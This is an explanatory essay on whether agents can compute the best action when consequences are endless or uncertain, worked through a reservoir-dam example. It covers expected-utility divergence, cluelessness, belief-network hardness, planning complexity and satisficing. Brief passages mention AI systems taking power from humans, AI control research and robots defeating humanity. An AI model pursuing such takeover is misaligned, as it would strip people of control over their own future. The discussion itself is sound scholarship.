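The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a broader result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considered an agent that is unsure how its environment works and gives some probability to every hypothesis that fits its observations and could be expressed as a computer program. Under his assumptions, the expected value of any action the agent has not tried before is undefined.

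His proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce huge numbers. A one-line program can multiply ten by itself a billion times, and a slightly longer one can produce a far larger number. If all programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest output from any of the first n. For any function that a computer can calculate, B(n) is larger infinitely often. He assumes that the probabilities shrink no faster than some such function. So infinitely many hypotheses have stakes larger than their improbability, such as a one in a trillion chance of a loss of more than a trillion. Each of these adds or subtracts at least 1, so the sum can't settle on a total.

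The result needs three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations.
- Those probabilities stay above some positive function that a computer can calculate.
- The agent's utility, the number that measures how much it values an outcome, has no limit, and its size stays above some computable function that also has no limit.

More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses fit any finite set of observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the proof to agents that act repeatedly and follow a policy, a complete plan for responding to whatever they observe. If utility has no upper or lower limit, every policy has an undefined expected utility, including the policy of never building anything, so the theorem doesn't support inaction.

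The 2009 proof also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, since such an agent is like someone who cares about their perception of their family rather than their family. The proof doesn't cover an agent that cares about the people below the dam, although he thinks it may be possible to extend it.

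Few analysts would give any weight to most of the hypotheses in the theorem. If the agent counts only people alive today, the number of deaths can't exceed the world's population, which limits the stakes. The theorem is a more serious problem for an agent that counts every future person equally and doesn't rule out any computable future.

De Blanc says the simplest repair may be to limit utility. If no outcome counts for more than 1 trillion dollars in either direction, and the hypotheses the agent hasn't examined have a combined probability of one in a million, those hypotheses can change the expected value of each option by at most 1 million dollars. They can change the difference between two options by at most 2 million, which is too little to reverse a balance of +11 million.

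But the limit creates an ethical problem. At 13 million dollars a death, the agent reaches 1 trillion at about 77,000 deaths, so it treats a flood that kills 100,000 people as no worse than one that kills 77,000, and it has no reason to prevent the additional deaths. A curve that levels off gradually avoids the sudden stop, but each additional death still counts for less than the one before. The value of saving one person then depends on how many other people are dying, which seems wrong to anyone who thinks each death matters equally.

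Leaving utility unlimited also causes a problem. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility has no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize is large enough that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance. The paper replies that a long and happy life could have infinite utility, so that no finite prize would tempt the agent. For the reservoir, that would bring back the refusal to trade lives for money, along with its problems with small risks.

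Another common solution is discounting, which gives later effects less weight. Suppose the dam's unexamined effects could add or subtract up to 5 million dollars of value each year. Without discounting, their total has no limit. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after the first century adds up to at most 8.7 million, so a balance of +11 million for the first hundred years would settle the choice. At the same rate, however, one death today outweighs 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Discounting also doesn't avoid the problem shown by de Blanc's theorem if the stakes within a single year have no limit.

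An agent can also lack a best option even when each option has a definite value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example without discounting, in which an agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. A dam would pose the same problem if its benefits grew with every year of delay but were lost if nobody ever built it. Each starting date would be worse than the next, so an agent that always preferred the better date would never build. It would end up with the worst outcome even though it could compare any two dates.

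### Effects whose direction nobody knows

So far the agent has known how large the missing factors could be, but it knows neither the size nor the direction of most of an act's distant effects.

The philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance to attack consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument. Acts that change which people come into existence have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts do this, and a great many trivial ones help to cause such acts. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. If Lenman is right, an agent that judges acts by their consequences has almost no basis for its judgments.

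Distant effects are unlikely to be trifling, though Moore hoped they would be. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and everyone either of you meets. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping, so the effects spread over the generations instead of dying away.

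The unforeseen effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose the dam has 10,000 of them, each independent and equally likely to add or subtract 1 million dollars. Many will offset each other, but the total will still be about 80 million dollars away from zero on average. Even if the foreseeable benefit were a certain 11 million, building the dam would have only about a 54 percent chance of turning out better than not building it.

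But the agent can still have a good reason to build. Each unforeseen effect is as likely to help as to harm, so its expected value is zero and the expected balance is still +11 million. Greaves distinguishes the option with the higher expected value from the option whose consequences will in fact be better, which we can almost never identify. Building the dam might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but for each way that could happen, there is an equally plausible way that leaving the valley alone could lead to one.

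The agent also only has to estimate the difference between its options. It doesn't need to predict everything that will happen if it builds, because outcomes that are equally likely whether or not it builds don't affect the comparison.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone takes a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

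Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, because the statistics need a starting assumption about how likely each result was. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted version, but thinks it clearly applies to the matching stories about the dictator. Her argument is convincing for effects like these, because there would be no reason to assign a 90 percent probability to one of two mirror-image stories. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, agrees that invisible high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

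In what Greaves calls complex cases, this symmetry fails. We have some reason to think one option's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better, some reason to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through its effect on how many children other families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on one side don't match those on the other, so nothing justifies giving the two sides equal weight.

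The reservoir may be a complex case too. Cheap power could draw thousands of people onto the flood plain, where a failure would kill them, or it could pay for a hospital that saves more people than a flood would kill. If the net value of these effects could be anywhere from −40 to +40 million dollars, the balance lies between −29 and +51 million. The answer is then open because this one factor is so uncertain, not because the list of factors is long. If the same effects were worth at most 8 million either way, the balance would stay positive, and the agent could build without settling the argument about them.

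Greaves is tentative about what complex cases mean for choice. A sceptic could say that a rational agent settles on one probability for each possibility and then uses expected value as usual. Greaves's alternative is to give the agent a set of probabilities, which may not rank the options. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

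### Factors nobody has thought of

The agent has heard of the flood plain and the hospital, but it may have overlooked other possibilities entirely. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, examines decisions by agents who know this about themselves. An agent can become aware of more possibilities by dividing one it already knew about, such as "the dam fails", into slow leaks and sudden collapses, or by meeting one that none of its earlier descriptions covered. No one can list these possibilities in advance, but an agent can learn which kinds of situation tend to produce surprises. For example, an engineer expects fewer surprises from the fiftieth dam of a standard design than from the first dam on a new kind of rock.

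The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks unawareness is a much bigger problem when an agent tries to improve the world as a whole. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, groups everything nobody has thought of into a "catch-all" hypothesis and asks what value to assign it. The possibilities we have thought of are a poor guide to that value because they aren't a random sample. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and everyone is more likely to think of what interests them or their friends.

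The possibilities we do know about are also very coarse. One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they have bad goals. He guesses that such work could lower the chance of AI systems taking power from humans and then spreading into space by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. It might prevent a takeover, or it might make AI companies complacent. He says he made up the numbers, because he thinks nobody has grounds for narrower ones. Some values within his ranges favour the research and others count against it, so he suspends judgment about whether it does more good than harm.

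A natural reply is that unknown factors, like the unforeseen births, are as likely to help as to harm and so cancel in expectation. In a 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. An agent that has just found an unexpected harm from its favourite project has some reason to expect others. A reader pointed out that the agent could then correct its estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions, with no clear way to combine them, which makes the catch-all a complex case in Greaves's sense.

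His conclusion applies to agents that give weight to everyone, everywhere and at all times. He accepts that in much simpler problems an agent can know enough to choose without relying on arbitrary guesses. An agent considering the dam may be in that position if it cares only about the valley over the next 50 years, but perhaps not if it cares equally about everybody who will ever live.

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West tried to estimate the size of the danger. He argues that people are often unaware of a consideration because they haven't finished thinking through what they already know. For example, if you know that people who give up beef will eat more small animals, such as chickens, and that small animals spend more days in bad farms per calorie of meat, you already have the facts that count against a campaign to reduce beef eating, even if you have never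 put them together.

West assumes that a rational agent can't predict which way further thought will move its estimate, since otherwise it should move the estimate now. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one option is, and let R be the average squared distance between v and the estimate that unlimited thought would produce. A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that unlimited thought would reverse the sign:

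chance of reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

For the reservoir, v is 11 million dollars. If the agent expects further thought to move the estimate by about 2.2 million (the square root of R), the chance of a reversal is at most 1 in 26. If it expects a move of about 11 million, the limit is one half, which is too high to help. This test is a weaker form of the condition at the start of the section, since it allows some chance of error and doesn't need a firm cap on every missing factor.

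The agent still has to estimate R. West suggests using the record of its past changes of mind, and he assumes that people usually think of the most important considerations first, at least in their own judgment. The reservoir's record is discouraging because the second surprise was twice the size of the first. The mosquitoes took 13 million off the balance, and the drought then added 26 million. If the agent expects another move of 26 million, the limit is still about 54 percent, even with the new balance of +24 million.

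West supports his approach with the example of chess programs, which search longer when their choice of best move keeps changing. A reader objected that these programs have reliable rules of thumb because they were trained on huge numbers of similar games, whereas the long-term future may not resemble anything we have seen. West agreed that this makes estimates of R less reliable, but not the inequality. He also accepts that his limit may not be small and that it doesn't cover facts the agent has never learned, such as an unsurveyed fault in the rock.

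His essay was one of 76 entered in a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges saw promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence about whether the replies succeed.

### What would justify cutting the list

Agents shorten the list of factors anyway. Savage, whose rule the reservoir calculation follows, discussed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Under his theory, taken literally, a person would choose once among complete plans for a lifetime, considering every possible state of the world. He thought this was absurd as practical advice. People actually work in what he called small worlds, which ignore most distinctions between states.

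The small world for the reservoir decision has two states, "the dam holds" and "the dam fails". The first covers both wet and dry years, under both good and bad mayors. Its value of 50 million dollars is best understood as an average over everything it covers. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance of a drought in which the stored water would save ten lives, worth 130 million in total. If the 50 million already allows for this, the agent can split the state into "no drought", worth 24 million, and "drought", worth 154 million, and the average is still 50 million. If the agent forgot about droughts, "no drought" is worth 50 million and "drought" 180 million, which raises the average to 76 million.

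Leaving a factor off the list does no harm if the values on the list already allow for it. An agent is justified in stopping there when more detail wouldn't change the choice. But the agent can't check that directly without adding the detail, and Savage admitted he had no general rule for choosing a "small world", his term for a simplified description of a decision problem. He thought it might always be a matter of judgment and experience.

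The designers of Dennett's robots faced the same difficulty. The frame problem began as a technical puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons by strict logic needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, listing what stays the same could take nearly 50,000 statements such as "moving the wagon does not change the colour of the walls". Researchers later found ways to replace these statements with a default rule that a fact stays the same unless there is a stated reason for it to change.

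Under the default rule, the program doesn't have to list everything that stays the same, but somebody still has to supply the stated reasons. R1 would still have left the bomb on the wagon if nobody had told it that things on a wagon move with the wagon. The wider philosophical problem is how an agent finds the exceptions that matter without trying to go through all the others, as the third robot did. Once the agent has found a factor, calculating its effect takes further work.

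The agent therefore has to justify leaving factors out without inspecting each one. Sometimes it can bound a whole class of factors at once. If all the farmland in the valley is worth 6 million dollars, all damage to crops and soil together can cost the farmers at most about that much, even if no one has considered particular causes such as salt, silt or geese.

Engineers could also compare their forecasts for 200 earlier dams with what happened over the next 50 years to learn how often a forgotten factor had reversed the balance. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* answers Lenman in a similar way, arguing from statistics that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we can't trace the effects of a single act.

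Records of this kind cover only measured effects, so they don't include what 200 dams did to the world's population five centuries later. An agent that counts those later effects equally can leave them out if it has no more reason to expect good than harm from them. If it has serious reasons on both sides, as with Greaves's bednets, it can't determine from the records or a longer list whether +11 million has the right sign.

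## How the work of calculating grows with the problem

Suppose the agent has a complete list of factors and knows how much it values every outcome. It may still be unable to work out which option is best, because the amount of calculation can grow much faster than the list.

To separate the causes of this growth, Stenseke starts with an agent that has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good the outcome of any action would be. To choose one of ten actions, the agent asks ten questions and picks the action with the best outcome. If it cares about three things whose values simply add up, such as deaths, money and fairness, it asks 30 questions.

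The work grows faster when the agent can combine its options. Suppose the reservoir has four optional safety measures: a larger spillway, a warning siren, a second road out of the valley, and moving the nearest hamlet uphill. A siren does little good if there is no road to escape on, so the agent has to evaluate combinations of measures. There are 15, counting each measure on its own. The order of the measures may matter too, for example if the new road makes it cheaper to haul concrete to the spillway. In that case there are 64 possible plans: 4 with one measure, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

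| Measures available | Plans with one measure | Plans with one or two, in any order | Any combination | Any combination, where order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

At a billion questions a second, the agent could ask about every combination of 20 measures in a thousandth of a second, but asking about every ordered plan would take about 210 years.

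These counts don't depend on any unproved conjecture. If the oracle's answers follow no pattern, any plan the agent hasn't asked about might be the best one, so it has to ask about them all. The effects of real measures usually do follow patterns. If the order doesn't matter and the siren and the road are the only measures that affect each other, the agent can ask 21 questions instead of about a million, with three for the combinations of those two and one for each of the other 18 measures.

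Other people's choices also multiply the possibilities. If three officials each choose among four actions at each of five meetings, the meetings can go in 4<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, ways. In general, N agents with M actions at each of L steps can produce M<sup>N × L</sup> histories.

### Whether rules are cheaper than consequences

Following rules may not spare an agent this work. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined the conditions an action must meet under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology (the view that acts are right if they obey moral duties), then analysed how long they take to check. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both needed exponential time in the worst case.

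Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2018) extended moral judgments from single actions to whole plans. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, the group's later work found that a machine can check a plan against two kinds of deontological rule in linear time, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check, but that judging the same plan by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are also NP-hard.

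The two results may differ because "following a rule" can mean different things. A machine can check a plan for forbidden actions by reading through it once. But if the rule forbids causing deaths, the machine has to predict which actions cause deaths, which is much of the work a consequentialist does. For the reservoir, a rule against "building dams that are too dangerous" would take more calculation to apply than a rule against "building dams".

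Rules can also save work by storing the results of earlier calculations. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations in which each action had a random value between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and then kept searching its records for the best one. A second chose any action with a positive value, which was much faster but produced worse outcomes. A third tried every action once and saved the best one for each situation as a rule. It did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the computing.

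But all three programs learned what an action did by performing it. Stenseke and Balkenius say that thorough exploration suits cases where no action has a devastating consequence. An agent deciding whether to build a dam that might kill 300 people can't build it to find out, so it has to predict the result without an oracle.

### Working out probabilities

A common tool for such predictions is a belief network, or Bayesian network. Each event is a point in a diagram, with arrows coming in from the events that directly affect it and a table of how likely it is for each combination of their outcomes. In a network for the reservoir, arrows would run from heavy rain and jammed gates to dam failure, from heavy rain to a blocked road, and from dam failure and the blocked road to the number of deaths.

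The chance of any event is the total probability of all the combinations of outcomes in which it happens. Thirty yes-or-no events have over a billion combinations, so a shortcut would help. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that finding exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard. Most experts believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. If they are right, no shortcut is fast for every network.

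His proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose you toss three coins, A, B and C, and want to know whether any result meets three conditions:

- A or B lands heads, or both do.
- A lands tails or C lands heads, or both.
- B and C don't both land heads.

A network can represent the puzzle with a point for each coin, a point for each condition, and a final point that is true only if all three conditions hold. Two of the eight results work (heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails), so the final point has a probability of 1/4. If no result worked, its probability would be zero. A fast way to tell whether that probability is above zero would therefore solve such puzzles quickly. This one is easy, but puzzles with many coins and three coins in each condition are NP-hard in general.

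Finding the exact probability also requires counting the solutions. Stenseke notes that this makes exact inference #P-complete, among the hardest counting problems associated with NP.

An agent could instead estimate the probability that the dam fails by simulating the network many times, drawing each event at random according to its table, and counting the failures. The number of runs it needs for a given margin of error doesn't depend on the number of events in the network. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating probabilities is NP-hard too when the agent has to account for evidence.

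Suppose inspectors have found water seeping through the dam. Only the simulated runs with seepage are now relevant. If seepage occurs in one run out of 50, the agent throws away the other 49 and the work takes 50 times as long, which is tolerable. If the evidence appears in only one run out of a trillion, simple simulation is useless. Better methods are faster in many networks, but Dagum and Luby's result means that none is fast for all networks and all evidence, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly after all.

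The amount of calculation depends greatly on the network's shape. If 100 yes-or-no events form a chain, in which each directly affects only the next, an agent can work along the chain in about 400 steps, even though there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a simple tree, where only one path connects any two points. Stenseke cites work by Johan Kwisthout on finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, which is tractable if either the treewidth is low or the best explanation is very probable. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast method for making estimates in networks without extreme probabilities, but a model of a dam may well contain such probabilities.

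As Stenseke points out, the agent can't choose a network's shape for convenience, because the simpler network may be wrong. An engineer could treat "heavy rain" and "the road is blocked" as independent by removing the arrow between them. This would make the calculation easier, but it would underestimate how often people are trapped when the dam fails.

### Planning when some facts are hidden

After the dam is built, somebody has to decide how much water to release each day and when to inspect the wall. Computer scientists model such sequences of decisions as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to each possible next state with a known probability.

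A long future doesn't by itself make these problems hard. *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems in time proportional to log h* (revised 1989) gives a method for finding an approximately best policy when later rewards count for less. Because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, planning for a million days takes only about twice as long as planning for a thousand. Weaker discounting adds more work. If each step counts for 99.9 percent as much as the one before, the work is about 30 times greater than at 97 percent.

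A problem can have too many states to work through even when its description is short. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the dam fit on a page but describe over a billion states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) report earlier results on problems with such short descriptions, in which the agent can see the current state and wants a plan that reaches a goal with a required probability. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete if the plan can take only a polynomial number of steps, and EXP-complete without that limit. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Its hardest problems, the EXP-complete ones, are provably intractable, whether or not experts are right about NP-hard problems.

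An agent can sample a few possible futures for each action instead of going through every state. That works even when the number of states is huge, but the time it takes grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent has to look.

Usually the agent can't see the whole state either. A crack inside the dam may be invisible, so the best action depends on the entire history of inspections. Stenseke reports two results about such partially observed problems. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that they are PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 2003 that finding the best policy is undecidable when the number of steps is infinite. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that undecidability also holds for problems with short descriptions.

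The undecidability result applies to finding an exactly optimal policy, but an agent that discounts the future can get as close to optimal as it likes. With the earlier limit of 5 million dollars a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after the first 200 years adds up to less than half a million dollars after discounting. An agent that plans for 200 years and ignores the rest therefore loses less than a million dollars compared with the best possible policy. Computing a 200-year plan may take far too long, but an algorithm for it exists.

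But approximation doesn't always help. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where the unattended children keep getting into new mischief. A regulator with fewer inspectors than dams has the same problem, because the uninspected dams keep deteriorating. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that for problems of this type, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy would earn any reward. If experts are right that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast solutions, then no fast method for them can always get within a given percentage of the best result.

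### The halting problem and the drone

Passamonti worries about calculations that never end. In his example, a military drone is on its way to bomb enemy aircraft when civilians gather at the target. The drone has learned three commitments from data: destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage, and respect international law. It has to decide whether to abort, and if it never stops calculating, it will carry out the strike it had already planned.

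Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would report in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that Turing's theorem makes such a machine impossible, but the designers only need a checker that works for this drone, not for every possible program. If the drone uses a neural network that takes in sensor data and produces "strike" or "abort" after a fixed number of steps, the designers know it will finish. Passamonti says his conclusion also holds for neural networks, partly because nobody can understand what they have learned, but the designers can count a network's steps without that understanding.

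Even if the program could run forever, its designers could add a timer that aborts the mission after two seconds without an answer. Passamonti doesn't consider this. He could reply that a machine stopped by a timer hasn't made a moral decision, since he thinks moral agents must always be able to make a new decision from new information. That would be an objection to calling the drone a moral agent, but the timer would still make it turn back.

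He also says that a human operator, unlike the drone, would always reach a decision, if necessary by asking a superior. But Seo and Thorson claim in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that humans and AI systems that don't use quantum computers both satisfy the extended Church–Turing thesis, which means an ordinary computer can simulate them without an enormous loss of speed. If they are right, Turing's theorem applies to the operator as much as to the drone. Operators do make decisions, so the theorem evidently doesn't prevent that. A drone's designers can also program it to ask a superior.

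### Kinney's argument about distant catastrophes

Kinney's case against longtermism uses Cooper's theorem, which is about calculations that are slow but do finish. He starts with two principles. A large enough loss would justify costly steps to prevent a harmful event that has any chance of happening, but no loss would justify them if the event has no chance. The duty to act therefore depends on whether the event's probability is above zero, and Cooper showed that determining this is NP-hard for an arbitrary network.

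Catastrophes might be easier to assess than other events, so Kinney adds a further premise. He asks us to imagine a spreadsheet of propositions, labelled only with numbers, and all the probabilities that connect them. You couldn't tell from the spreadsheet which propositions describe something terrible. A catastrophe could therefore be anywhere in the network, including at a point as hard to assess as the last one in Cooper's puzzles.

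The argument depends on the difference between a probability of zero and a tiny one. In a puzzle with 100 coins and one solution, the final point has a probability of about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. If preventing a death is worth 13 million dollars, removing a risk of that size to all 8 billion people would be worth less than a trillionth of a dollar. An agent needs to distinguish such a probability from zero only if the possible loss is vastly larger than 8 billion deaths or has no limit.

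The first of five objections Kinney discusses is that longtermists only need to assess a few events, such as nuclear war, and don't need a method that works for everything. He replies that we have no reason to expect an event to be in a part of the network where calculation is easy just because it is disastrous.

The second objection is that longtermists only need networks that science supports. Kinney accepts this for climate change and nuclear war, where good models or historical evidence exist. But most disasters longtermists discuss involve things larger than particles and smaller than planets, and he thinks science predicts these badly. In 2022, he wrote that catastrophe from AI lacked the kind of data-supported models that exist for the climate.

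The third objection is that if no event can cause a loss greater than b, and prevention always means giving up at least c, the agent can ignore any event whose probability is at or below c/b. Kinney answers that checking whether a probability exceeds a threshold is also NP-hard, for any threshold between zero and one half.

His proof doesn't appear to establish this. He supposes that a fast threshold test exists and infers that we could use it to show that either an event or its opposite has a probability above the threshold. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so for any threshold below one half, this is true without a test. He then derives from this fact that a sufficiently probable combination of events exists, but that derivation can't show that the test would solve a hard problem.

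The conclusion is still true, and it follows from Cooper's theorem. Take one of Cooper's puzzles and add a biased coin whose chance of landing heads equals the threshold, say 1 percent. Then add an alarm that sounds if the coin lands heads or the puzzle's conditions all hold. The alarm has exactly a 1 percent chance of sounding if the puzzle has no solution, and a slightly higher chance if it has one. A fast threshold test would therefore quickly show whether the puzzle has a solution.

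A fast test that worked for every threshold would also solve the counting problem, because an agent could use it to find the exact probability. For a puzzle with 100 coins, this would take about 100 questions, each halving the range in which the answer could lie.

The alarm's chance of sounding may exceed 1 percent by less than 10<sup>−30</sup>, so these hard cases are almost exact ties. The reservoir's break-even point is a failure chance of about 1.28 percent, where the expected deaths cancel the gain of 50 million dollars. If the true chance were within 10<sup>−30</sup> of that figure, the agent might never learn which side it was on, but a wrong choice would cost it practically nothing. (Not every hard case is a near tie. When the agent has to take very improbable evidence into account, even a rough estimate can be hard to get.)

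The fourth objection is that the agent can approximate. Kinney replies that simple simulation can't handle evidence in general, and that Dagum and Luby's later method assumes that no combination of events is certain or impossible. He also points out that halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. If an estimate within 0.05 takes one minute, an estimate within 0.0001 is 500 times as precise and takes 500², or 250,000, minutes, which is about 174 days.

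The reservoir decision doesn't require that much precision. If the simulated chance of failure is 1 percent, the agent only has to know that the true figure is below 1.28 percent, a margin of 0.0028. At Kinney's speeds that takes a little over five hours. Including the evidence about seepage would multiply this by 50, to about 11 days, if the estimate stayed at 1 percent. Simulations are also easy to split among computers, so 1,000 computers could finish even the 174-day calculation in just over four hours. Kinney's point is much stronger for very rare events, because an agent would need about a billion runs to see a one-in-a-billion disaster even once.

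The fifth objection is that an event with zero probability can still happen. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any instant between three and four o'clock, the probability that it arrives at exactly 3:30 is zero, but it could still arrive then. You could have a reason to prevent such an event if its result would be bad enough. Kinney calls this a deep problem and says longtermists would need a new decision theory to make use of it.

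### What Kinney's readers replied

One reader objected that nobody forecasts with the intractable models in Kinney's argument, since nobody could get a number out of them. The reader said that people use tractable models, and that what matters is whether those models predict well. The reader thought only Kinney's reply to the second objection dealt with this. Kinney answered that people may handle complicated inference well in familiar settings, as a tennis player does when returning a serve, but that someone who calls a catastrophe possible may be unknowingly contradicting their other beliefs.

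That seems true, but it gives the agent a reason to check its model against experience, and the agent can do that without a fast method for every network. Another reader pointed to forecasters with good track records. Kinney suggested that these forecasters run something like a good simulation in their heads, which works if they give every event some chance of happening.

This reader then asked why longtermists can't also give every event some chance and concentrate on the most probable ones. Kinney worried that they would spend more and more on less and less likely disasters. But the option he thought best for them resembles what an analyst does for a dam: give every event a positive probability, limit how bad events can be and how much precautions can cost, and hope that simulation gives an accurate enough estimate.

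The disagreement then moved from computation to which model to use, which a faster algorithm wouldn't settle. The same reader compared forecasting a catastrophe from AI to forecasting an election, where we group countless detailed possibilities into a few outcomes and assign each a probability. Kinney replied that we understand how votes produce a winner and have no comparable understanding of advanced AI. The reader agreed that we understand AI much less well, but thought we understand it well enough to give catastrophe a positive probability, and probably a substantial one.

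### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

All these hardness results describe how the work grows across an infinite family of cases, including the worst ones, so a single case can't be NP-hard. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" will immediately give the right answer about whether a particular dam is worth building. The agent may not know which program is right, but a theorem about all networks doesn't show that the agent's own network is difficult.

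Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects ways to get around such results, and opposes the argument that computational complexity will keep AI systems from becoming much more capable than humans. One of its main examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the best route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that would add less than five kilometres.

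An agent can also change the problem. Gwern mentions warehouse robots that don't need to see as well as people do because people have marked the floor for them. Similarly, an engineer who can't predict exactly how a flood will move through a valley can build a spillway large enough for any plausible flood. The spillway costs money, but the engineer no longer needs the exact prediction.

None of this guarantees a good answer. A method that works on road maps may fail on an unusual network, and the example of the restless children shows that some problems are hard even to approximate in general. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and his results support that if "perfect" means finding the best action in every case. He also notes that classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill meant their principle as a standard for judging acts and didn't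 expect people to calculate it each time. An act can meet that standard even if the agent found it by a rule of thumb.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes a similar point about harmful machines. If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, that limits every ordinary computer and plausibly human brains too. But robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a way to solve such problems in general.

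## Deciding when to stop calculating

An agent that can't finish a calculation can stop partway and act on what it has. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described a simple way to do this, called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

Suppose the agent is looking for a reservoir design and will accept any with a balance of at least 10 million dollars. The first design has a balance of 4 million, so the agent keeps looking. The second has a balance of 11 million, so the agent builds it and never learns that the third would have had a balance of 25 million.

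A satisficing agent searches forever only if no option can reach the level it requires. If no design can bring in more than 50 million and the agent requires 60 million, it will never build anything. This is the behavior the argument for safety predicts, but it happens because the required level was badly chosen, not because the list of factors is endless.

The best stopping level depends on the cost of assessing another design. Suppose each assessment costs 1 million dollars, each new design's balance is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 50 million, and the agent can go back to earlier designs. If the best design so far has a balance of 40 million, the next one has a 1 in 5 chance of beating it, by 5 million on average. The expected gain from assessing it is then 1 million, equal to the cost, so the agent should stop once it finds a design with a balance of at least 40 million.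 If each assessment cost 4 million, the stopping level would fall to 30 million.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian note that researchers have calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems. But they say Simon's work led to no general account of how to design an agent with limited resources. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz worries that simple satisficing rules may do much worse than a more careful analysis, especially when the stakes are high.

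### What more calculation is worth

The search for a design illustrates the general principle that calculation should continue only while the expected benefit exceeds the loss from calculating longer. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Horvitz defines the net value of computation as the expected improvement in the choice minus the loss from the extra computing.

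Suppose the reservoir's chance of failure is either 0.5 percent or 2 percent, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. A study of the site would reveal which is correct:

| | Risk is 0.5% | Risk is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if the agent builds | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
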